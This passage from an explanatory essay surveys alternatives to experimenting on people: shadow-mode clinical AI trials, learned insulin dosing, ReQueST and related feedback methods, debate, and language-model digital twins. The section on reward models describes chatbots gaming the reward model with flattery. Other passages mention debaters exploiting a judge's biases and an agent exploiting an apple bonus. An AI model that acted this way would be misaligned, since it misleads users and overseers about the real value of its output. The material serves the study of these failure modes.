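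The next stage is shadow mode, in which the system makes recommendations about current patients but their doctors don't see them. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to do this, after simulation studies, in two trusts of Britain's National Health Service. An ethics committee approved the plan in January 2022. Off-duty doctors then reviewed batches of patient data with the system's recommendations.

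Shadow mode changes nothing for the patients, so even a strict ban on experiments would allow it. It can expose software faults and obviously dangerous doses. But when the AI and the doctor disagree, it shows only what happened after the doctor's choice, just as the old records do.

Imperial College London planned a follow-up study, *AI Clinician XP2*, in which doctors in four intensive care units would see the recommendations at the bedside. It was to have 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, and to prepare for a large randomised trial. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but a copy of its registry entry last updated that February lists its status as unknown. No results from either study appear to have been published by October 2026, and the large trial doesn't seem to have started. The review *Corticosteroids in septic shock* (2026) still describes the AI Clinician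 as an example of a method.

Showing recommendations to doctors is safer than letting a machine control the drip, but doctors don't catch every mistake. Festor and colleagues had 38 intensive care doctors treat a mannequin in a simulated ward, with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers had invented the advice and made some of it unsafe by recommending extreme doses. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if cases where they asked for a senior opinion are included. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones. The doctors were under no time pressure and the errors were large, so supervision might work less well in a busy unit or against subtler mistakes.

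Learned policies have progressed further with insulin dosing. Blood sugar responds within hours and nurses measure it several times a day, so an AI system gets frequent feedback and doctors can correct a bad dose quickly. In 2023, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* described a policy that learned by choosing doses for a computer model of patients. Its developers tested it in simulation, then asked experts to compare its doses with hospital doctors' doses without telling them which were which. They then tried it on 16 patients. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and nobody had severely low blood sugar. But the trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened under ordinary hospital care.

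A randomised trial of another insulin system addressed that weakness. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), Ying and colleagues randomly assigned hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to doses from an AI system or from doctors, without telling the patients which. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of such trials, reports that over five days, patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses senior specialists chose. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 2.7 percentage points worse to 8 points better with the AI, which was enough to show that the AI wasn't much worse. The review describes the system as machine learning, but it may not have used reinforcement learning,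 so the trial is more useful as an example of how to test a learned policy than as evidence about whether offline reinforcement learning works.

Much of the newer work has not yet been tested in a trial. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) trained an insulin policy on data from 5,228 patients and compared it with senior clinicians, but the evaluation used records and expert judgement. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (2026) limits its policy to treatment levels that doctors had used, and presents the result as a hypothesis for a trial to test.

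An AI system could sometimes learn from existing randomised trials instead of running its own experiments. The review of corticosteroids describes researchers who pooled data from randomised trials of these drugs to estimate which sepsis patients benefit from them. An AI system learning from such data wouldn't have to guess why a doctor gave the drug, because patients were assigned to treatment at random. But it could learn only about treatments that somebody had been willing to test on people.

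## Asking people about hypothetical outcomes

Some treatments are too unpleasant for anyone to test, so no trial will show how people respond to them. An AI system could instead describe such a treatment to people and ask what they think. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a training method based on this idea, called ReQueST. The system generates examples of hypothetical behaviour, a person rates them, and the system starts acting only when the person is satisfied with what it has learned. ReQueST is meant to put these questions to real people, unlike Hibbard's acting agent, which puts similar questions to modelled people.

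### How ReQueST works

At the start, the system doesn't know how its surroundings respond to its actions, what the person wants or which situations are dangerous. It first uses records of earlier behaviour to train a world model, which predicts what happens next given a situation and an action. The records can come from people acting safely, though Reddy and colleagues mostly used random actions in their tests.

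The system then uses the world model to make up short scenes, and the person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks learn to predict these labels. Together they form a reward model, which gives each step the score

reward = Σ p(c) · R_c.

Here p(c) is the average probability that the networks give to label c, and R_c is a fixed reward for that label. In one test, good was worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10. A step with an 80% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe would score 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the system would prefer a neutral step.

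People's time is expensive, so the system chooses its scenes carefully. It looks for the scene τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ).

J(τ) estimates how useful the person's answer would be, p(τ) is how likely the scene is according to the world model, and λ sets how much weight realism gets. If λ is 0, the system may generate scenes that could never happen.

Ideally, J would measure how much the answer improves the system's later behaviour, but nobody can compute that for realistic tasks. Reddy and colleagues use four simpler goals instead, and the system makes a separate scene for each. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe what the resulting scenes looked like in a car racing game:

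| The system looks for a scene that… | Reason | In the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| makes the four networks disagree | The answer will probably change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| gets the highest predicted reward | The reward model may be wrong about it | The car follows the road round a bend |
| gets the lowest predicted reward | Ordinary behaviour contains few dangerous examples | The car heads straight onto the grass |
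| differs most from earlier scenes | The examples should cover many kinds of behaviour | The car stands still |

The networks can all be unsure without disagreeing. If all four put the chance of danger at 50%, the scene may just be ambiguous. If two put it at 90% and the other two at 10%, the person's answer will show which pair is wrong.

After the person has labelled a batch of scenes, the system retrains its networks and generates new scenes. Once the person is happy with the scenes that the reward model rates best and worst, the system can start to act. It uses the world model to predict where different plans would lead, and follows the plan with the highest predicted reward.

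### What the tests found

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. It trained near the goal, but the final test started it in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any of them, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods could collect feedback only on places the agent had been. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

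Reddy and colleagues deliberately made this test easy for ReQueST by giving it the rules of movement and letting it query any point on the map, including points the agent couldn't have reached in one step. The racing game was harder because the system had to learn a world model from images. Its score peaked near 1,700, according to Leike and Reddy's chart, while the other methods stayed below 1,000. Realistic scenes worked best in this game, and leaving out the lowest-reward scenes hurt performance the most.

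Inventing scenes doesn't always help. In the map test and another with handwritten digits, ReQueST did better than the other methods when the final test conditions differed from the training conditions, but when they matched, it did no better and sometimes did worse. In all these tests, a program that knew the right labels stood in for the person, so the results don't show whether real people could answer the questions.

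Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with human contractors. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring a three-dimensional arena, with instructions not to fall off its edge, and the researchers trained a world model on the recordings. Rating 700 invented clips took much less time, ten hours in total. For each clip, contractors drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing from moment to moment.

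The agent's task was to eat three apples. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to eat all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times first. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were contractors' mistakes. The trained ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its attempts. When the researchers removed every recording with a fall and trained again, the new agent was about as safe, so the system could learn to avoid a danger that was absent from its recordings.

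But the researchers still chose the reward model's settings by testing how well the agent did in the actual arena, which they admit wouldn't be possible in a real application. Their world model was too blurry and inconsistent to replace those tests. They had also added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, and the agent sometimes collected it by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

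A world model of people would also be harder to learn. The contractors moved around freely, and the random actions in the earlier tests didn't depend on the situation, so those records showed fairly well what each action does. The effect of an action is often harder to tell from records about people. A world model trained on the volunteers' records, without data on who was lonely, would predict that check-in messages make people worse off. Even if someone rated the predicted outcomes honestly, the system would learn to withhold messages that help.

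### A version people can play

ReQueST's successors are still mostly about games. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) point out that ReQueST keeps a person waiting while it computes each batch of scenes. MoP-RL, a later method that asks people to compare scenes, has the same problem. In their method, DROPJ, a person plays inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, occasionally crashing on purpose. The person then compares pairs of clips from these sessions and says whether safety was the reason for each choice.

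The reasons affect training. If someone rejects a clip because it is unsafe, the reward model's target might be a 100% preference for the other clip, compared with only 75% for an ordinary preference. A model that starts at 50% is twice as far from the first target as from the second, so safety has more influence on what it learns. In tests with real users, letting people play reduced computing time, and giving reasons could make the agent safer, though sometimes it also drove more slowly or became less safe in another way.

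The method still needs good records. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including some past failures or staged accidents, such as a vehicle gently hitting a foam barrier. It is less clear how to stage a similarly safe failure in a conversation about grief. Training also takes time. The world model for a simple racing game with potholes and other cars took 42 hours to train on a computing cluster.

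### When a model answers in people's place

Developers of chatbots also train reward models, for a practical reason. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a paper from 2023, explains that a reward model removes the need to ask people about everything the system produces during training. People compare some pairs of replies, and the reward model learns scores that fit their choices, usually with the formula

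P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The chatbot can then practise on replies that the reward model scores and no person reads.

But training also rewards the chatbot for finding the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a chatbot's honest replies vary in value to the user, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the reward model scores them correctly. One reply in a hundred is pure flattery, which is worth 0 to the user but gets a score of 2. The chatbot writes several replies and sends the one with the highest score.

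| Replies to choose from | Average score from the reward model | Average worth to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

Choosing from a few replies helps, because the chatbot sends better honest replies. With 500 to choose from, it almost always finds a flattering one. The reward model's score rises as the number of replies grows, so a developer who looked only at the score would think the chatbot was still improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

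*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to judge pairs of replies. The researchers trained other reward models on its judgements and then optimised chatbots against those. As the chatbots moved further from their original behaviour, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell, while the scores from the trained reward models kept rising. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with picking the best of many replies. A penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, a common safeguard, didn't measurably improve the gold-standard score the chatbots reached at a given distance from that behaviour.

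More answers from people would make the reward model more accurate, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, the average gain in quality can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons people have made, and σ is how much replies vary in quality. K limits how far the system may move from its original behaviour, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given question. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies. The system has learned nothing about other replies, so it can't expect to do better than the best of those 2M, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

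If every reply suits every question (p = 1) and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9σ, while 300,000 allow up to 5.2σ. Making 300 times as many comparisons therefore raises the limit by only about a third. Based on the formula, a reasonable point to stop optimising is when K exceeds about log(pM). Beyond that, the comparisons allow no further gain, and more optimisation mainly risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

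Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula fitted the results closely. But they used a large reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues did. Neither study measured how real people's approval changed, and people could be wrong in ways that a model isn't.

The problem has persisted through several changes in training methods. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that it also affects methods without a separate reward model. Retraining on fresh human feedback slows it, but each round helps less than the last. Developers can also combine several reward models, or score uncertain replies pessimistically, as some researchers do with rare treatments in hospital records. ReQueST's highest-reward scenes are another partial remedy. In the invented example, the user would soon see a flattering reply and could mark it down.

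### Approval learned from existing text

People have already written a great deal about what they approve of. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler proposed using existing text to build broad models that predict human approval and disapproval. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services with limited tasks, and these models would help keep the services in line with what people want. A gardening robot, for example, wouldn't have to ask whether it may cut down a neighbour's tree, because many complaints and court cases already cover this.

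Such a model would cover far more situations than the few hundred clips in the apple test, and today's language models can already give a plausible opinion on almost any act someone describes. But it would mostly learn the views of people who write in public. It could predict that most people like a friendly message when they are lonely, but not whether Ben does. It would also have little relevant data when an AI does something nobody has written about.

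A model of approval can be over-optimised like any other reward model, so it also matters how developers use it. If the chatbot in the table used the reward model only to discard the worse half of its replies, then picked at random from the rest, it would send flattery about 2% of the time. When it picks the best of 500 replies, it sends flattery about 99% of the time. So using Drexler's models as a goal to maximise seems less safe than using them to check plans made for other reasons.

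### Experiments made up only of people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argue that researchers need to study the people who answer the questions as carefully as the machines that learn from the answers. People have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can't work through very complicated problems. Some answers also depend on the community. For example, if one person entrusts money to another in a game, how much the second should return may vary from place to place.

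Helping people reason is one way to get better answers. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Irving and Askell imagine someone choosing between holidays in Alaska and Bali. One system objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The person can judge this exchange even if they didn't know either fact beforehand.

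Debate may not work with real people. Irving and Askell suspect that it makes good judges better and bad judges worse, since a system could win by exploiting a judge's biases. They suggest testing this with experiments in which people play every role, including those of the AI systems. This lets researchers study difficult moral questions before any AI can debate them well.

These are still experiments on people, but volunteers can agree to them, and arguing about holidays is unlikely to hurt anybody. The experiments can show that a method fails even when the debaters are human. A success would be weaker evidence that the method works with AI debaters, because an AI might find ways to mislead the judge that no human would think of. The AI comments in the Zurich experiment already seemed more persuasive than human ones.

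### Why people's answers can mislead

Asking about hypothetical outcomes works best when people can easily recognise a bad one, such as falling off a cliff. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to judge a long series of drug treatments or the management of a public transport system. People can also be wrong about how they would feel. Healthy people tend to imagine life with a serious illness or disability as worse than the people living with it report. Ben might likewise misjudge what a year with an engaging chatbot would be like.

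A system could ask people who have already used the chatbot for a year. But those who hated it probably stopped using it early, so the answers would come mostly from people who liked it. Long-term users may also have changed in ways that Ben wouldn't want for himself.

The wording of a question also affects people's answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people preferred a health programme that would save 200 of 600 lives for certain over a gamble with the same expected result. When others read that 400 people would die under the programme, most preferred the gamble. A system could tell lonely people that 60% of those who get messages feel better, or that 40% don't. If its reward depends on their approval, it will learn to use whichever wording gets more approval. Irving and Askell suggest asking people to choose in light of a particular argument, which may produce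 more thoughtful answers, but somebody has to choose the argument.

A question can also affect the person who answers it. Asking Maya how much she would enjoy a cigarette right now might make her want one. ReQueST's lowest-reward scenes would be a bigger problem, because the system looks for the worst outcome it can predict. In a racing game, that means driving onto the grass. For someone whose husband has just died, it could mean a vivid description of spending the rest of her life alone. Developers could filter out such scenes, but they would first have to predict which ones would do harm, as with any rule that allows only harmless tests.

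More realistic questions would probably give better answers. Someone who plays through a week of being ignored by a chatbot, as DROPJ's users play through a car crash, can judge it better than someone who reads one sentence about it. But making the simulation more realistic also makes it more like the experiment it was supposed to replace.

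## Language models standing in for research participants

A researcher can ask a language model to answer as a particular person would after a week with a cold chatbot, instead of asking someone to imagine that week. Researchers call such a model a simulated participant, or a digital twin if it imitates a specific real person. Developers also have language models play customers, but they do this to test AI agents. An AI system could test how a thousand simulated lonely people react to being ignored for a day without hurting anyone, unless the simulations can suffer. How much it would learn about real people depends on whether they would react the same way.

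### Copies of 1,052 Americans

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues tried to simulate 1,052 real adults from across the United States. The current version, revised in 2026, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Each participant first talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, knowing that it was an AI. The interviewer followed an existing script and improvised follow-up questions. For example, it asked people to tell the story of their lives, and it asked whether they or anyone close to them had ever been arrested. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

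Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of people's attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments from published psychology papers. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

Building a twin takes much less work than collecting the interview. The researchers put the transcript into the model's prompt, told the model to imitate the person, and asked it up to four questions at a time. They built other twins from demographic facts such as age and political party, a short self-description, the person's other survey answers, or the interview and survey answers together.

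To keep the twins from copying answers, the researchers removed the answers to the questions they were asking from the survey data in the prompt. They also dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150. The model could still infer some answers. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a boss.

### What "85%" means

The 2024 version became known for the figure of 85%. This sounds like 85 correct answers out of 100, but the twins got fewer than that. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review of ways to validate simulated data, explain that the figure compares the twins with the people themselves. People don't always repeat their own answers after two weeks, so the researchers divided the twins' accuracy by the participants' consistency. The current version gives these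 results for the General Social Survey:

| Who or what answers | Matches with the person's first answers | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

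A rule that always gives the most common answer, using no information about the individual, already scores 75% in the last column. The two-hour interview raises this by 12 points. Most of that gain doesn't require the full interview, because twins given only a random fifth of each transcript still matched 67.1% of answers.

The score can also exceed 100%. Suppose Ben is torn about a question and says yes on 80% of days. His answers on any two days will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always says yes will match him 80% of the time, so its score will be 80/68, or 118%.

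Park and colleagues found that interviews and survey answers also helped the twins predict personality, but not choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of the twins given the most information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice was off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins acted more like the rational money-maximizers described in economics textbooks than people did.

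The five experiments are more relevant to an AI system that may not run its own. One tested how much the perceived intent behind a harmful act affects blame. Twins with only demographic facts exaggerated the experiments' effects by a median factor of 8.2, and adding interviews and survey answers reduced this to 4.9. The twins distinguished large effects from small ones well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes, but five experiments are too few to rely on this result.

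In one of the five, people showed no significant effect. Twins with demographic facts showed a significant effect, twins with survey answers showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, and twins with interviews correctly showed none. A researcher who had run only the simulation would have had to guess which result was correct.

The twins' attitudes were also too predictable from their political ideology. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average link between the two was 0.26 for people, 0.57 for the demographic twins and 0.38 for the best-informed twins. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, but they had designed the study and collected the data before that.

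### Centaur and its critics

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict participants in general instead of copying particular people. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on over ten million decisions people had made in psychology experiments. Their 2025 paper in Nature, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, claims that the model can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

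The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* acknowledges that the collection of experiments is valuable. It also reports the main result, that Centaur predicted people's individual responses better than existing psychological models in 159 of 160 experiments. It disputes what this success means.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. According to the news report *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and it could be made to respond in a thousandth of a second. Bowers concludes that Centaur can't be trusted beyond its training data. He also objects that it explains nothing about the mind, much as a digital clock can agree with an analogue one without showing how the analogue clock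 works.

One of Centaur's successes illustrates this second objection. In the two-step task, each first choice usually leads to one place but occasionally to another, and people can win a reward wherever they end up. Suppose someone picks the left door, ends up by chance in the room that the right door usually leads to, and wins. A person who plans ahead will pick the right door next time, while a person who repeats whatever worked will pick the left one again. Centaur reproduced the mix of planners, repeaters and people in between. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for this kind of planning.

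In the same news report, Binz says that researchers could use Centaur to design experiments on a computer before running them on people, or to develop new theories. An AI system that only has to predict people doesn't need a theory of the mind, but a model that reaches human answers in an inhuman way could fail as soon as the task changes. The digit test suggests that Centaur does fail in this way, even though the test is an experiment that can be described in words.

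### Effects that people don't show

A simulated participant is most useful if it reacts to the same treatments that people do. Language models are much better at reproducing the effects found in people than at showing no effect where people show none. Hullman and colleagues report a test by Cui and colleagues (2025), who repeated 156 randomly chosen studies from psychology and management with language models. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none.

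Suppose a company has 100 ideas for helping lonely users, and 20 of them would work. If a model detects 81% of the good ideas, it will approve about 16. If it also finds an effect for 83% of the 80 useless ones, it will approve about 66 of those. Only about one in five approved ideas would work, which is no better than picking ideas at random. This example is pessimistic because the two percentages are maximums that may belong to different models, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect.

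The models also did worse on studies involving sensitive topics such as race and gender, where the share of main effects they reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

Memory may account for some of the successes. A model that has read about a famous experiment can give the right result without being able to predict a new one. Only one of 53 studies in an earlier review compared models with people on new scenarios.

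Even a model that is usually right can badly misestimate an effect. Suppose its predictions of how people feel are correct on average, but it slightly overestimates the mood of people who got check-in messages and slightly underestimates everyone else's. The errors cancel in the overall average, but add up when we compare the two groups. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues describe, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only about 40% of the time.

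Hullman and colleagues conclude that replacing people outright requires a model whose training data didn't include similar experiments and whose errors don't affect the estimate. Researchers can sometimes check the first condition, but checking the second normally requires data from people. A researcher with enough of that data to be sure would have little need for the simulation.

### Who differs from the average

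Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, asked whether digital twins' answers can be interpreted the way psychologists interpret people's. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each. Six language models answered 17 tasks on behalf of these people, with an average accuracy of 68% to 72%.

But the twins were poor at predicting how people differed on a single question. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks it was no better than chance. The twins did much better when Zhang and Ma compared each person's pattern of answers across questions with their twin's. This is an easier test because almost everybody agrees more with "I care about my friends" than with "I enjoy arguments". A model that predicts this will get the pattern roughly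 right for both Ana and Ben, even if it can't predict which of them enjoys arguments more.

The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 well-known biases in judgement, and often answered more sensibly than people do. A test of anchoring, the influence of irrelevant numbers on people's estimates, asked how many countries there are in Africa, and three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93% of the time. In an imagined decision about a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but the five models with reported figures refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

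Zhang and Ma also used surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether the twins responded to circumstances. Telling the models the date and what was happening at the time barely changed their accuracy, and one model stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% whatever it was told. This is worrying for anyone who wants to replace experiments with twins, because experiments are meant to show what happens when circumstances change.

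Richer information about a person made the twin's personality scores more accurate, but the individual questions never related to the traits exactly as they did for people. A neuroticism score of 4 might therefore mean something different for a twin than for a person.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, looked more closely at the difference between averages and individuals. They compared people's answers in 12 two-condition experiments from the Twin-2K-500 dataset with those of digital twins that the dataset's creators had made using GPT-4.1-mini.

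People and twins may both give higher answers in one condition than in the other, which would make their answers correlate even if the twins knew nothing about individuals. So Wang and colleagues subtracted each condition's average first. The remaining correlation measures whether a person who answered higher than others in the same condition also has a twin that did. Here are four of the 12 results, with effects in standard deviations:

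| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the same choice in different words) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Sunk cost (money already spent) | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Proportion dominance (the share helped, as opposed to the number) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

In the framing experiment, the twins came close to the right average effect but gave essentially no information about who differed from it. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The twins' average effect was in the right direction in only 7 of the 12 experiments. The highest correlation, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the direction of their average effect was wrong.

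Newer models helped only a little. Wang and colleagues tested six models on a study of how negatively 1,056 Democrats and Republicans thought the other party saw their own. This should be an easier test, because the answers depend directly on people's party. Moving from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4 roughly halved the error in the averages, but the correlation with individuals' answers rose only from 0.19 to 0.22.

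Park and colleagues got a much higher correlation, about 0.64, on survey questions with ordered answers. Their twins used a stronger model and were given more information about each person. The task was also different, because people's attitudes tend to be stable and related to other things they say. How someone will react to an unfamiliar situation is harder to learn from an interview.

### Combining simulated and human answers

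Researchers don't have to choose between people and simulations. With a method called prediction-powered inference, they can use a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. Hullman and colleagues give this formula for estimating an average:

estimate = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ − λ · [(1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ) − (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ)].

Yᵢ is person i's answer, n is the number of people who answered, and f(Xᵢ) is the model's prediction for person i. The last sum covers the predictions f(X̃ⱼ) for N other people who haven't answered. The weight λ controls how much the predictions count.

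Suppose 100 volunteers receive check-in messages for a month, then rate their mood at 6.0 out of 10 on average. The model predicted 6.8 for them, and it predicts that 10,000 similar people who got no messages would have averaged 7.0 if they had. The model's prediction for the volunteers was 0.8 too high, so we shouldn't trust the 7.0. But the two predictions also suggest that the volunteers' average is 0.2 lower than the larger group's would be. With λ = 1, the formula adds this difference to the volunteers' actual average and gives an estimate of 6.2. With λ = 0, it leaves out the model's predictions and gives 6.0.

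The model's overall bias toward cheerful predictions cancels out because it affects both sets of predictions. This works only if the volunteers come from the same population as the others. If volunteers are more outgoing, for instance, the model's error for them may differ from its error for everyone else.

We can work out how many people the method saves. If N is unlimited, the average prediction for the larger group has no random error, so the variance of the estimate is

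Var(Y − λF) / n = (σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_F + λ²σ_F²) / n.

F stands for the model's predictions, σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of the answers and the predictions, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_Y/σ_F. Substituting this gives

σ_Y²(1 − ρ²) / n.

Without the model, the variance would be σ_Y²/n, so the model can reduce it by at most a fraction ρ², the squared correlation. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of people, a study that achieves this maximum reduction needs only n(1 − ρ²) people for the same precision.

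| Correlation ρ | Share of the human sample saved | People needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 960 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

With n human answers and N simulated ones, the variance falls by a fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated answers. If there are only as many simulated answers as human ones, the saving is half what unlimited simulated answers would give. For a treatment effect, the relevant correlation is roughly the one within each condition. Even unlimited simulated answers would save at most 6.7% of participants in the best experiment that Wang and colleagues studied, and fewer than one in 1,000 at their median correlation of 0.028.

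They also tested whether the twins could make up for the missing 10% when a study recruits only 90% of the people it planned to. This is possible only if the correlation is above about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1), and none of the 12 experiments reached that. At the studies' actual sizes, the twins never made up the shortfall in 500 attempts per experiment.

Other applications have done somewhat better. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas by Broska and colleagues (2025) that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The simulated decisions were worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 by the formula above.

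The correlation of 0.64 for survey questions would be more useful, and might reduce the number of human participants needed by around 40%. But researchers would have to interview each person they simulate, and Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. That expense makes sense if researchers plan to ask the same simulated people many later questions.

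The formula has a more basic limitation under a ban on experiments, because it needs answers from people who received the treatment. If volunteers may take part, simulations could reduce how many of them have to try an unpleasant treatment. But if nobody may try it, there are no human answers to correct the model with.

### Where simulations are useful

The evidence is strongest for piloting, meaning trying out a study before people take part. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns published studies into programs and runs them on simulated participants. Twelve social scientists each used it to rebuild a study they knew, and reviewed 98 problems the tool had flagged, such as missing or conflicting details. They found it useful for planning studies but stressed that simulated results are no substitute for human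 evidence. A simulated run can reveal that an instruction is missing even if the model's responses are nothing like a person's.

Using a language-model pilot to choose which treatments to test is riskier, because models exaggerate effects and predict some that don't exist. It might still help when effects are large. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Manning and colleagues (2024) in which a model predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it failed to predict were among the smaller ones.

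Simulations can estimate averages fairly accurately when similar questions have been asked before. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a model on over 12 million published sets of results for groups such as young women or people with degrees, from about 40 European countries. The model starts from the national result for a question and predicts how a group's result will differ from it. Because it needs no interviews, it is attractive where privacy rules are strict.

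On familiar kinds of opinion surveys, Imam's model correctly predicted the direction of 84.3% of group differences, compared with 76.8% for a simple statistical model. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about as well, and they did better on new questions, where only 3% to 4% of their predicted answers would have had to change to match the published results, compared with 4.7% for Imam's. On a set of mostly repeated questions, it was more accurate to assume that each group still differed from the nation by as much as last time. Imam founded the company that sells the model and hasn't released its weights or named its sources, so nobody else can fully reproduce these results.

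Individuals are harder to predict, especially from records companies already have. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had a model write descriptions of people from their film reviews or shopping histories, then used the descriptions to simulate how demographic groups would answer surveys. The descriptions rarely worked better than telling the model a single fact, such as a person's sex. They helped more when the researchers knew which group each person belonged to, or built the descriptions from earlier answers to the same survey.

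A companion chatbot might have something closer to an interview, because its users tell it about their lives for months. It could perhaps use those conversations to predict Ben's views on religion or work. The evidence gives much less reason to think it could predict how he would feel after being ignored for a day.

A substitute for experiments would be most useful to an AI system in situations that nobody has faced, but the evidence that language models can provide one is weakest there. Imam used his model to forecast what passengers will do when a city closes part of its metro for months. A standard formula from transport planning predicts that 9.3% of affected riders will change their behaviour. The model predicted 11.8% when it started from that estimate and 45% when it didn't. Without the estimate, its predictions also barely depended on how long the delays were.

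Imam recorded the forecast and the scoring rule in advance, so once the metro closes, we can check whether the model was right. A developer who simulates ignoring lonely users can't check the result if they are never allowed to ignore real ones.

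## Simulated users for training and testing AI agents

AI agents now change flights, refund orders and book appointments. To train or test one, developers need customers for it to talk to, and if they use real ones, some will get the wrong refund. So developers often have a second language model play the customer, as a simulated user. Playing a customer is harder than answering a survey on someone's behalf, because the simulated user has to respond to whatever the agent does throughout the conversation.

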